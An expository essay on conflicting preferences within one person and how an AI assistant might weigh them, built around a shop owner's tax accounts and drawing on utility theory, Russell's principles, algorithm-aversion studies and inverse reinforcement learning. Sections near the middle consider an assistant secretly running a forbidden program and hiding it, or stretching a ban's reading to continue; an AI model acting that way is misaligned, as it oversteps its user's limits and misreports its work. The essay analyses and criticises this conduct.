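# Conflicting preferences within one person, and how an agent decides which of them not to optimise

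## Conflicts within one person and the principle of satisfying preferences

One person's preferences can conflict, and an agent whose task is to satisfy them then cannot satisfy them all. Suppose that Mara, who runs a small shop, has to file her tax return by midnight and has not finished her accounts. Her assistant is an AI agent, a program that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and it could finish the accounts within the hour by running an accounting program. Mara wants the accounts done by the deadline, but she distrusts that program and does not want it working on her books. The assistant must either go against her wish about the method by running the program or go against her wish about the result by letting the deadline pass.

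Philosophers and economists studied inconsistent preferences long before anyone could build such an assistant. The problem is now a practical one in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, because an influential proposal is to build machines that pursue only human preferences. Conflicts between people raise further questions, especially about fairness, but these don't arise in Mara's case because both wishes are hers.

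### The basic terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that it is comparative and subjective. "Mara likes coffee better than tea" expresses a preference, and it is a fact about Mara, not about the drinks. "Coffee is good" doesn't express one, because it makes no comparison. A preference may also have a strength. Mara's preference for coffee over tea is slight, but her preference for tea over seawater may be very strong.

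An outcome preference concerns what results. For example, Mara would rather file on time than pay a fine. A process preference concerns how a result comes about, and the person holds it for its own sake. Mara would rather write her sister's birthday card herself than send one written by a program, even if the wording were identical. Her distrust of the accounting software could reflect either kind of preference. If she only fears wrong entries, she has an outcome preference for correct ones and believes the software may get them wrong. She has a process preference if she would object even to a flawless program.

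Mara orders soup every day, though salad is on the same menu, and an observer infers a revealed preference for soup. If she tells a friend that she likes salad better, that is her stated preference. Her informed preference is what she would prefer if she had true beliefs and time to reflect. If the soup contains something that makes her ill, her informed preference may well be for salad. A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have or act on, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes.

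### Why contradictory preferences yield no utility function

An agent that maximises usually maximises a utility function, which gives every option a number so that u(A) is greater than u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a function can represent a person's ranking only if the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

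Both conditions follow from how numbers are ordered. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a utility function ranks every pair of options, including pairs the person has never managed to rank. If her preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, the function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself.

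Circular preferences of this kind can arise even when each judgement has a reason behind it. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from Schumm, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the balls of the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. An assistant she sends to fetch the best box cannot do so, because for each box there is another that she prefers.

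Acting on the preferences pair by pair would leave the person worse off. A stamp collector with circular preferences might pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she would have her original stamp and 30 cents less, and an assistant that followed each preference in turn would have made all three trades for her. This "money pump" works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier trades, so a collector who notices the pattern and stops can escape the loss, though she still has no utility function.

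Some gaps in a person's ranking close in exactly one way once she learns more or reflects. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. A third sort may never close, because the person cannot compare the advantages of the options. The encyclopedia's example is someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids of Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. An assistant can hope to resolve the first sort of gap by gathering information, but not the third.

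So if Mara wants the software run because of the deadline and left alone because of her books, and hasn't decided how to weigh the two, she has no utility function to give her assistant. Any function the assistant uses will include a judgement between them that she didn't make.

### Contradictions, trade-offs and changes of mind

A person can have contradictory preferences because she can rank the same options in more than one way. Logicians usually take it as part of the meaning of "prefer" that whoever prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A, but she may do so across different rankings. Partial preferences rank options in one respect, such as price or appearance, while total preferences rank them all things considered. Someone looking for a flat may prefer one for its price and another for its light. This is an ordinary trade-off as long as she has a total preference, say for the cheaper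 flat at the current difference in rent, and an assistant that knows this preference has a clear instruction. Her preferences are truly contradictory if her total ranking is missing or circular, or if she gives two total rankings, perhaps one in what she says and another in what she does.

Some apparent contradictions disappear once the options are fully described. Erna, a dinner guest in another of the encyclopedia's examples, turns down an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. Her choices seem contradictory only if the options are described by what she eats. She is polite, and taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) adopts a definition of preference that allows for such differences. It covers preferences among lotteries over complete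 futures, that is, among gambles on everything that will happen. A future in which the software did Mara's accounts is different from one in which she did them herself, so process preferences can be ranked together with outcome preferences, although Mara still has to do the ranking.

A change of mind is a different case. If Mara reads an independent audit of the software and stops distrusting it, her ranking changes, and the assistant serving her tonight follows the ranking she has now. Her preference changed because her belief did, just as someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities no longer cares which toothpaste contains it. Tastes can also change without any new information. An agent that plans for decades faces a harder problem, because it has to choose which date's preferences to satisfy. Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035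 or some average over time, and he leaves the question open.

### Four places where conflicts arise

Mara's is a conflict of result against method. Both wishes concern the same evening, and she would sincerely own up to both.

Other conflicts involve trade-offs between now and later. A person might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. In the standard economic model, each day of delay divides the value of a good by the same factor, 1 + r, where r is the person's discount rate. Let v₁ be the value of one apple and v₂ the value of two. Her first preference requires v₁ > v₂/(1 + r). Her second requires v₂/(1 + r)⁵¹ > v₁/(1 + r)⁵⁰, and multiplying both sides by (1 + r)⁵⁰ gives v₂/(1 + r) > v₁, which contradicts the first, so no constant rate fits both preferences. A rate that declines as the delay gets longer can fit both, but if she still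 discounts the same way on day 50, she will then prefer one apple that day to two the next.

Philosophers and economists disagree about which of her two wishes has the better claim. John Rawls held that rationality demands equal concern for all parts of one's life, which supports her wish for two apples. Derek Parfit thought of a person as a chain of overlapping selves, some more closely related than others. On that view, she may discount the wishes of her distant future self much as she might discount a stranger's. Many economists treat a constant discount rate as the standard of rationality and departures from it as errors, but Paul Samuelson, who proposed the constant-rate model in 1937, expressly denied that it had any connection with welfare.

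A person's first-order preferences, which are about things in the world, can also conflict with their meta-preferences, which are about their own preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) mention people who notice racist or sexist instincts in themselves and wish they didn't have them. It seems obvious that the meta-preference should win in that case, but Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. For example, someone may love the crime series she watches every night but vaguely feel that she ought to prefer opera. An assistant that cancelled the series and booked the opera would serve her badly.

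A person's stated preferences can also conflict with the preferences their behaviour reveals. Neither is reliable enough to settle the conflict alone. People do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. Behaviour can mislead too. Russell points out that a machine that watched someone lose at chess, and assumed that the player was perfectly rational, might conclude that the player preferred to lose.

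These kinds of conflict can overlap. When a smoker says she wants to quit and then lights up, her words conflict with her actions, her present preferences with her later ones, and her first-order wish to smoke with a meta-preference against it. An assistant may treat her differently depending on which description it uses.

### Russell's three principles

According to the preference-satisfaction principle, an agent should aim only to bring about what the person prefers. Its best-known version for AI is in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which gives developers three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

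Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future" (quoted from the book in Li, 2021, *Free Will and Machines*). On that reading, meta-preferences count too.

The first principle doesn't settle what Mara's assistant should do. Running the software realises her preference about the outcome but frustrates her preference about the method, and leaving it alone does the reverse. To determine which option realises her preferences more, the assistant needs a way to weigh a missed deadline against an unwanted method, and the principle doesn't provide one. Counting preferences doesn't help either, because the count depends on how someone chooses to list them. Mara's wish to avoid a fine, a letter from the tax office and a sleepless night could be listed as one preference or three.

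Because the second principle keeps the machine uncertain, it can go on learning and may uncover a hidden verdict of Mara's, but it can't uncover a verdict she hasn't reached. The usual mathematical model of the three principles is the assistance game. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes its standard form: one human and one robot share a single utility function, which only the human knows and the robot must learn. The model therefore assumes that the person has a complete and transitive ranking from the start. Russell notes that researchers have extended it to people who are imperfectly rational or do not know their own preferences, but not knowing one's ranking is different from not having one.

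Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to hold back. The robot in the game can act at once, defer to the human or do nothing, and Russell expects that a robot unsure of human preferences will generally defer. But if Mara's assistant does nothing at midnight, it is in effect deciding against the deadline.

Li argues that, under the third principle, a machine that repeatedly sees an addict take a drug will conclude that he prefers the drug, and will miss his wish to stop. This overlooks that Russell counts requests, commands and even inaction as behaviour, so an addict who says he wants to stop has supplied evidence of that wish. His words and actions still conflict, however, and none of the three principles determines which the machine should believe. Russell himself lists human irrationality and changing preferences among the open research problems.

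### What else an assistant could aim at

Preferences are one of several possible targets. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six, mainly for the case of one person and one agent. The right-hand column below applies them to Mara.

| Target | The agent does what... | For Mara's assistant, plausibly |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the person tells it to do | Run the software, if she typed "get this filed tonight" and no more |
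| Expressed intentions | the person means it to do | File tonight, by some means she had in mind, which probably excludes the software |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour shows she prefers | Unclear, if she has never opened the software and never missed a deadline |
| Informed preferences | she would want if rational and informed | Depends on how reliable the software really is |
| Interests or well-being | is objectively best for her | Run it, if the fine would hurt her more than the likely errors |
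| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | File an honest return on time, though perhaps not behind her back |

Gabriel finds problems with each target. If an agent follows instructions literally, people may, like King Midas, get exactly what they asked for and regret it. Intentions can be mistaken or harmful. Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, because many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour and observers rarely see people in emergencies. People may also prefer things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, or want little because they have adjusted to having little. Informed preferences avoid mistakes of fact and reasoning, but the agent has to filter what it observes to identify them, and a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself. Acting on a person's interests rules out much self-harm, but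 theft may be in her interest and she is still not entitled to steal. If the target is values, someone must decide which values and whose. Gabriel still leans towards values, partly because moral principles can let a person direct the agent while setting objective limits on what it may do.

Only the revealed and informed versions are preferences in the sense used here, so a designer who chooses a target further down the table is no longer following the principle of satisfying preferences. Choosing a target also does not end the conflict. It can settle a conflict between what Mara says and what she does, because the assistant then goes by one of them. But Mara may also give two instructions, "file tonight" in the morning and "keep that program away from my books" in the afternoon, and an assistant that follows instructions still has to decide between them.

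The assistant can respond to this conflict in four ways. It can weigh the two preferences by giving each a strength and acting on the stronger; the result then depends on figures such as the size of the fine and the chance of a wrong entry. It can discard one of them, for instance because Mara formed it in a panic at eleven at night. It can correct one, replacing her distrust with whatever she would think of the software if she knew its record. Critics doubt that an agent that discards or corrects preferences is still satisfying them. Finally, it can ask her, which leaves the decision with Mara as long as she is awake and her answer at eleven at night is one she would also have given at noon.

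## Wanting the task done while distrusting the method

Mara may want to keep the accounting program away from her books because she believes it makes mistakes, dislikes having a program do this work at all, wants to do her own bookkeeping, or suspects that the program would influence her. She might use the same words to her assistant in each case, but the right response would differ.

### Telling the sources of distrust apart

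Someone may not want a program to do her books because she fears mistakes, which is a concern about results. She may also dislike having a program do the work, which is a process preference and would remain even if the program were flawless. Wanting to do the books herself is, strictly speaking, a process preference too, but it rules out more, because hiring a human accountant wouldn't satisfy it either.

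Mara may also be wary of being steered by a powerful optimiser, a system very good at finding ways to reach its goal. Suppose the program's maker also sells loans to small businesses. The program might sort her expenses in ways that are each defensible but together make her shop look short of cash, and she might then take out a loan she would not otherwise have wanted.

Three questions help tell these sources apart. Would she still object if she knew the program's true error rate was low? Would she object to identical books produced another way, such as by a human accountant? Would she still object if she could inspect and change every entry before anything went to the tax office?

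| Source of the distrust | Low true error rate | Identical books from an accountant | Right to inspect and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the program fails | Objection disappears | She accepts them | Objection weakens, because she can catch mistakes |
| Process preference against the program | Objection stays | She accepts them | Objection stays |
| Wish to do it herself | Objection stays | She objects | Objection weakens if checking feels like her own work |
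| Wariness of being steered | Objection stays | She accepts them, if she trusts the accountant's motives | Objection weakens if she can check independently |

A low error rate doesn't address someone's fear of being steered towards a loan, because it measures how often mistakes happen, not whom they favour. Two wrong entries in a hundred are harmless if they fall at random, but not if both push the person towards the loan.

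Real answers will be less tidy than the table. Mara can distrust the program for several reasons at once, and her answers about imagined situations are stated preferences, which the wording of the question can sway. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), an article by two legal scholars, also attributes resistance to algorithms to diverse mechanisms, and lists agency and control first among the internal ones.

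### What the distrust is worth in Mara's case

Suppose that finished accounts are worth 100 to Mara, that an error costs her 400, and that leaving the accounts unfinished counts as 0. If the program makes an error with probability p, running it is worth

100 − 400p.

Mara believes p is 30%, which makes the program worth 100 − 120 = −20, so given that belief she is right to refuse. If p is actually 2%, the program is worth 100 − 8 = 92, and she would want it run if she knew. The program breaks even when p is 25%, so to decide correctly she only has to be right about whether p is above or below 25%.

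Suppose she also has a process preference against the program, with a strength of c on the same scale. Running it is then worth 100 − 400p − c. At the true error rate of 2%, a process preference of 50 leaves 92 − 50 = 42, and the assistant should still run the program if it goes by the sum alone. A process preference of 120 leaves 92 − 120 = −28, and the assistant should not run it because of her distrust, even though she was badly wrong about the errors. At this error rate, the break-even process preference is 92.

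A weaker process preference still matters when the program is less reliable. With c at 50, the break-even error rate is 12.5%, compared with 25% for someone indifferent to the method. A program that errs 15% of the time would therefore be worth running for that person, but not for Mara.

The assistant can easily count Mara's fear of errors twice. At the error rate she believes, she expects to lose 0.3 × 400 = 120 to errors. If the assistant asks how much she dislikes the idea of using the program and she answers "120", she may be reporting only that expected loss. Subtracting 120 from 92 would then count errors a second time, because the 92 already accounts for them at their true rate. The assistant has to ask instead how much she would mind using a program that she knew did the work as well as she does.

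Steering also changes the cost of each error. The figure of 400 applies only if errors are accidents of ordinary size. If they fall where they harm Mara most and cost her 5,000 each, an error rate of 2% is enough to cancel the whole value of the accounts.

Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, builds the difference between belief and dislike into a formal model. An evaluator sees a piece of work, knows whether it came from a human or an algorithm, and receives an imperfect signal s of its quality q. She approves the work only if the quality she expects is at least c, where c is her dislike of that kind of worker. If her beliefs and the noise in the signal both follow normal distributions, the quality she expects is a weighted average:

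expected q = (τ₀μ + τₛs) / (τ₀ + τₛ)

Here μ is the quality she expected from that kind of worker beforehand, τ₀ is the precision of that expectation, and τₛ is the precision of the signal. As the signal becomes very precise, the average approaches s and her prior opinion of algorithms stops mattering, but c does not change. So an aversion that fades as information improves comes from belief, and one that persists comes from dislike. This is the reasoning behind the question about the true error rate.

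### How people react when a program errs

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on a program that outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced much of it to seeing the program make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had gone on to do. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and errors, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned a dollar.

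The model was the better bet in every group and would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across five experiments, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and those 610 were still among the least likely to bet on it. The pattern also appeared in a task about airline passengers, where people's forecasts had nearly twice the model's error.

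Much of this reluctance seems to come from low confidence in the model. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model perform. Seeing their own larger errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in themselves. But confidence doesn't explain all of the reluctance, because most people who were equally confident in both forecasters still bet on the human. A wish to rely on themselves doesn't fully explain it either. In one experiment, the alternative to the model was a stranger's forecasts, and seeing the model err still made people less likely to choose the model. They chose the model over a stranger more often than participants in other experiments chose it over themselves, though Dietvorst and colleagues warn against comparing separate experiments too closely.

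Accurate information can strengthen Mara's false belief about the program. If her assistant shows her the program's last hundred entries with the two wrong ones marked, she may trust the program less, even though its record is far better than she had assumed. Her reaction to the evidence is therefore an imperfect guide to whether she would still object if she understood it correctly.

### A small right to change the result

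The same researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants who could alter the model's forecasts were far more likely to choose to use it. A longer working paper by Dietvorst and colleagues gives the following shares of participants who chose the model.

| Task | Participants | Chose a model they couldn't change | Chose a model they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
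| Pupils' test scores, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 73–76% |
| Airline passengers by state, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75–77% |
| Pupils' test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 68–71% |

The size of the adjustment people were allowed to make hardly affected whether they chose the model. In the online test-score experiment, 71% chose it when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 71% when the limit was five and 68% when it was two. Participants knew that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, so moving a forecast by two could correct very little of the error. Beliefs about accuracy can't easily explain why such a small adjustment changed so many decisions, and these people seem to have wanted some control over the result.

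People who could overrule the model generally did better, because more of them used it. In the airline task, however, people who could change ten of the twenty forecasts by any amount did no better than people who had to use the model unchanged or not at all.

Mara's assistant could similarly offer to let the program prepare the accounts while she approves or corrects every entry before filing. This might ease a fear of errors and of being steered, and partly satisfy a wish to do the work herself. But if people consent almost as often with a limit of two percentiles as with a limit of ten, as in the experiments, a designer can get their agreement while giving them almost no control. A button that changes only the rounding might persuade someone to agree without giving her the real control she wants over her books.

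### Newer replications and reviews

Later research suggests that algorithm aversion is less general than the early experiments implied. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. They also cite earlier studies in which people turned to friends rather than recommender systems for books, films and jokes, so the kind of task may matter a good deal.

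The kind of mistake also affects whether people avoid an algorithm. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, presented by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman in 2026, describes four experiments. One directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion. Its results suggest that blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise recognise, contributed to the effect. Another experiment used a large language model in a reasoning task. Participants avoided the model more after a blatant mistake than after an equally large one that was harder to spot. They similarly avoided another person who had made the same blatant mistake, which looks more like a judgement of competence than a dislike of machines.

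In Antoniou's own experiment, participants heard that answers to economic questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, then judged whether the answers were correct. They did not systematically favour the economists. Favourable beliefs about chatbots could have offset a dislike of them, but Antoniou finds no sign of that in the data. The task was a weak test of dislike, since participants did not have to delegate anything to a chatbot.

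Two large reviews from 2025 combine the results of earlier experiments and report them as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pools 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People leaned towards AI (d = 0.27) when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise leaned against it (d = −0.50). MIT Sloan gives sales forecasts and the dating of paintings as examples of tasks where people tend to prefer the machine. An owner who thinks her shop works like no other may not count bookkeeping among these tasks, even if it seems to belong there.

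Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pool 440 effects from 76,142 people and find a mild average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). The aversion is smaller in more realistic experiments and close to zero in the most recent years, particularly for judgements of performance and competence. This is roughly what one would expect if much of the early aversion was a belief that the programs were poor, and the programs then improved, but the review can't establish the cause.

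The assistant cannot infer what Mara thinks from these averages. If responses are normally distributed, a d of −0.21 means that a randomly chosen response to AI is less favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human only about 56% of the time. If the assistant dismissed her objection as a well-known bias, it would be relying on a weak tendency that varies with the task and that she may not share.

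### When people care how a result comes about

Economists have studied process preferences as "procedural utility". In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2004) argue that people value how a result comes about as well as the result itself, and they connect this with psychological needs such as autonomy and competence. In one of their examples, self-employed people tend to report more satisfaction with their work than employees do, even when income and working hours are held constant, and Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to independence. People who value independence may be more likely to become self-employed, so these comparisons don't establish how much everyone else would gain from it. Still, they make it hard to dismiss a wish like Mara's as confusion about results.

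How much people will give up for control seems to depend on what is at stake. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on finance and dating with 841 participants. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. The descriptions varied the expected return (3% or 21%) and whether the participant or the adviser had the final say. The average answer was 3.75 on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), too close to the midpoint to show a preference for either. Across the experiments, both control and results affected people's choices, but their relative weight differed between investing and dating. An assistant therefore can't measure Mara's process preference once and apply it to every task. She might put it at 120 for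 her books and at 5 for sorting her holiday photographs.

Surveys on self-driving cars show how an objection can persist when people are fully informed without being a process preference. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys about cars that, in an unavoidable accident, would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people. In one, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in a car that always protected its passengers. They also opposed laws that would require cars to sacrifice their passengers in this way.

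The scenarios stipulated what the car would do, so doubts about its reliability can't explain the reluctance. A passenger who would object just as much to a human driver sacrificing her is expressing an outcome preference. She wants to survive, and this conflicts with her own view of what cars ought to do. If an engineer treated her reluctance as distrust of technology and gave her more safety statistics, they would not address her objection.

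### What people say about agents and influence

Research on AI agents that act for their users is newer and covers trust more than steering. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most participants used chatbots often but had never worked with an agent. They generally completed the tasks and were impressed, but they also found that the agents presumed their trust without earning it and didn't adapt to different ways of working together. The sample is too small to show how common these complaints are, but the study shows that people can have them even when the task succeeds.

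*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the answers. Many respondents distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. Mara might make the same distinction about her books, allowing no program unless she says so.

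Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale widened one of their categories to include remarks about AI being biased or influencing its users, which suggests that some people brought this up unprompted. But the answers averaged only 40 words, so they mostly record what came to mind first. Someone wary of being steered may not think to mention it, and people whom a system has successfully steered may not have noticed anything to report.

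### Whether another route satisfies the objection

The assistant may know that Mara objects to a method but not know which other methods her objection covers. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher whose wider project is combining a person's preferences into a single ranking, illustrates this with a preference for "no artificial genetic modifications". Suppose a laboratory can make wheat resistant to a fungus by editing one gene, and breeders can produce the same wheat by crossing and selecting plants over many generations. Would the bred wheat satisfy someone with that preference?

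Whether the wheat is edited or selectively bred matters if she objects to the laboratory technique. It doesn't matter if she is wary of people redesigning living things to suit their purposes, because selective breeding does that too, only more slowly. Nor should it matter if she only fears that the edited wheat is unsafe to eat, since the two plants are the same and any danger in eating one applies to the other. Her words fit all three views, and people who use a word like "natural" may never have had to decide which one they hold.

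Mara's assistant faces the same difficulty if it thinks of writing its own short program to add up her invoices. This would meet her objection if she distrusts one company's product, but not if she doesn't want any program to do her books. A clever agent will find many such substitutes, and the more eager it is to finish, the more likely it is to choose the reading of her objection that lets it continue.

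### Why hiding the method fails her

Suppose instead that the assistant runs the program at eleven at night, files the return and tells Mara in the morning only that everything is done. She is delighted, but the assistant's aim was to bring about what she prefers, and she preferred that the program not touch her books. A preference concerns what happens, not what the person believes has happened. Someone who wants a faithful husband doesn't have one if he is hiding an affair. In Mara's sum, a process preference of 120 still brings the value down to −28, because the sum doesn't depend on whether she finds out.

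Even if Mara's distrust was mistaken and she would have agreed had she known more, the assistant could have told her the error rate and asked for her consent. Secrecy makes a difference only if she might have refused after hearing the facts, and then it goes against what she would want if informed as well as what she wants now. An emergency that left no time to explain could excuse acting before telling her, but not keeping it from her the next morning.

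A company that judges its assistant by customer satisfaction still has a practical reason to hide the method. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes earlier evidence that people are often less satisfied with a decision once they learn that an algorithm made it, so the company would see better scores if the assistant kept quiet. An assistant that learned from Mara's reactions would treat her delight as approval of the program, when she had approved only of accounts she thought had been produced another way. It would then be more likely to do the same next month.

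Concealing the method also takes away Mara's chance to check the work. Two returns in a hundred would contain an error, and she would have no reason to look for it, even though she answers to the tax office for what she files. But if she has said that she doesn't care how the accounts get done and doesn't want to hear about it, she has chosen the assistant's silence.

### What a ban on a method adds

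So far, Mara's distrust has been one consideration that a large enough benefit could outweigh. If she tells the assistant outright not to use the program, she also limits what it may do with her books, which it can access only because she allows it. Similarly, if a client tells her broker never to buy tobacco shares, he exceeds his authority by buying them, even if he makes her a profit.

The ban could be represented as a very strong process preference, say 10,000 instead of 120. But the assistant would still be comparing that number with its own estimate of the benefits, and both can be wrong. If it estimates Mara's objection at 50 when the true figure is 120, it calculates a gain of 42 instead of a loss of 28 and goes ahead when she needed protection. A ban works even when the assistant misjudges her. It is also easier to verify, because she can find out whether the program ran but can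 hardly tell whether the assistant weighed her wishes honestly. For someone who fears being steered, that may be the main reason to ban a method instead of explaining her dislike of it.

If Mara's only reason for the ban was her false belief about errors, obeying her means giving up accounts worth 92 to her. The assistant may tell her the true rate and ask her to lift the ban, if it also gives her the case against the program and accepts a refusal. When it isn't clear whether the ban covers a program of the assistant's own, the cautious reading is that it does until she says otherwise, because a narrow reading would let the assistant set the limits of its own authority. If she can't be reached before midnight, the assistant can still put the invoices in order, draft a request for more time and leave the calculations for her.

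## Why behaviour alone cannot show which preference counts

When Mara keeps the program away from her books, she may be acting on a process preference or on a false belief about how often it errs. Her assistant cannot tell which from her behaviour alone, however long it watches, because how it interprets what she does depends on what it assumes about how well she chooses.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

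In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem of starting from optimal behaviour and finding the reward function it optimises. An assistant that knew Mara's reward function could optimise it in situations where it had never seen her act, and do so more competently than she does.

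More than one reward function always fits a person's behaviour. For example, doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, leaves the same actions best. This ambiguity does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen the person in enough different environments.

People's mistakes cause more trouble. The usual way to allow for them is to assume noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, on which a person takes action a with a probability proportional to

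exp(β × value of a),

where β measures how reliably she picks the better action. Suppose Mara refuses the program in nine months out of ten. The odds are 9 to 1, so the model puts the value of refusing above the value of running the program by ln 9/β, or about 2.2/β. Refusing comes out as better for her whatever positive number β is. The model leaves room for an occasional slip, but it reads a mistake she makes every month as a preference.

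The model's predictions would not reveal the problem either, because it predicts that she will refuse nine times in ten, and she does. Steinhardt and Evans point out that machine learning is good at matching observed signals but less useful for hidden quantities, such as preferences. Skalse and Abate note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the true relation between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any model in current use.

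People may also still be learning what works. The assistant may learn little from Mara's early refusals if she had never used such a program. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone choose badly at first and then improve. They prove that some methods can recover the reward in some of these cases, and that no guarantee is possible in others. The guarantees depend on an assumption about how the person improves, for example that her choices approach a noisily rational pattern over time.

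### Three explanations of one refusal

An observer who doesn't know how a person errs has to infer both her reward and her planner, the terms Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and blind spots. A planner p and a reward R fit the person if p(R) = π, where π is her policy, or what she does in each situation.

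Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. To prove this, it is enough to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three of the pairs that always fit are easy to write down. Applied to Mara's refusal, they look like this.

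| Planner | Reward for refusing | Reward for running the program | What an assistant maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Keep the program away |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Run the program |
| Refuses whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

All three rows predict exactly what Mara does. In the first she is perfectly rational, in the second she reliably does the opposite of what she wants, and in the third she wants nothing and refuses by reflex.

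The second and third rows are implausible, but two sensible explanations of Mara's refusal are just as hard to tell apart. On the earlier figures, she refuses if she wants only correct accounts but believes the program errs 30% of the time. Her reward then favours the program, and her planner contains a false belief. She also refuses if she knows the true error rate but has a process preference of 120 against the program, in which case her planner is sound and her reward is against the program.

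Showing her the program's record and seeing whether she relents would not settle which preference counts. Her response is good evidence for anyone who already assumes that people choose better with accurate information, but her behaviour can't establish that assumption. If she relents, an observer could conclude either that the record corrected her belief or that the assistant wore her down. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, including after reading any record.

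The same problem arises with manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that people really like the product. If the bookkeeping program steered Mara into a loan, her behaviour could mean that she wants loans whenever her books look bad. It could also mean that her preferences never changed and she chose badly under pressure. Only the second explanation treats the steering as interference, but it is also worrying, because an agent that believes Mara's choices serve her reward poorly has a reason to take those choices away from her.

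An agent with no idea which reward is right cannot guarantee a small loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result that whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst loss possible. Suppose the assistant can only run the program or not run it. If it runs the program and Mara hates it, the loss is the worst possible, and the same is true if it doesn't run the program and she wanted it. Tossing a coin halves the expected loss in the worst case, and no other rule does better.

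### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually favour the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the rule fails here, although it seems well suited to rejecting needlessly odd theories such as "she reliably does the opposite of what she wants". They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the theory.

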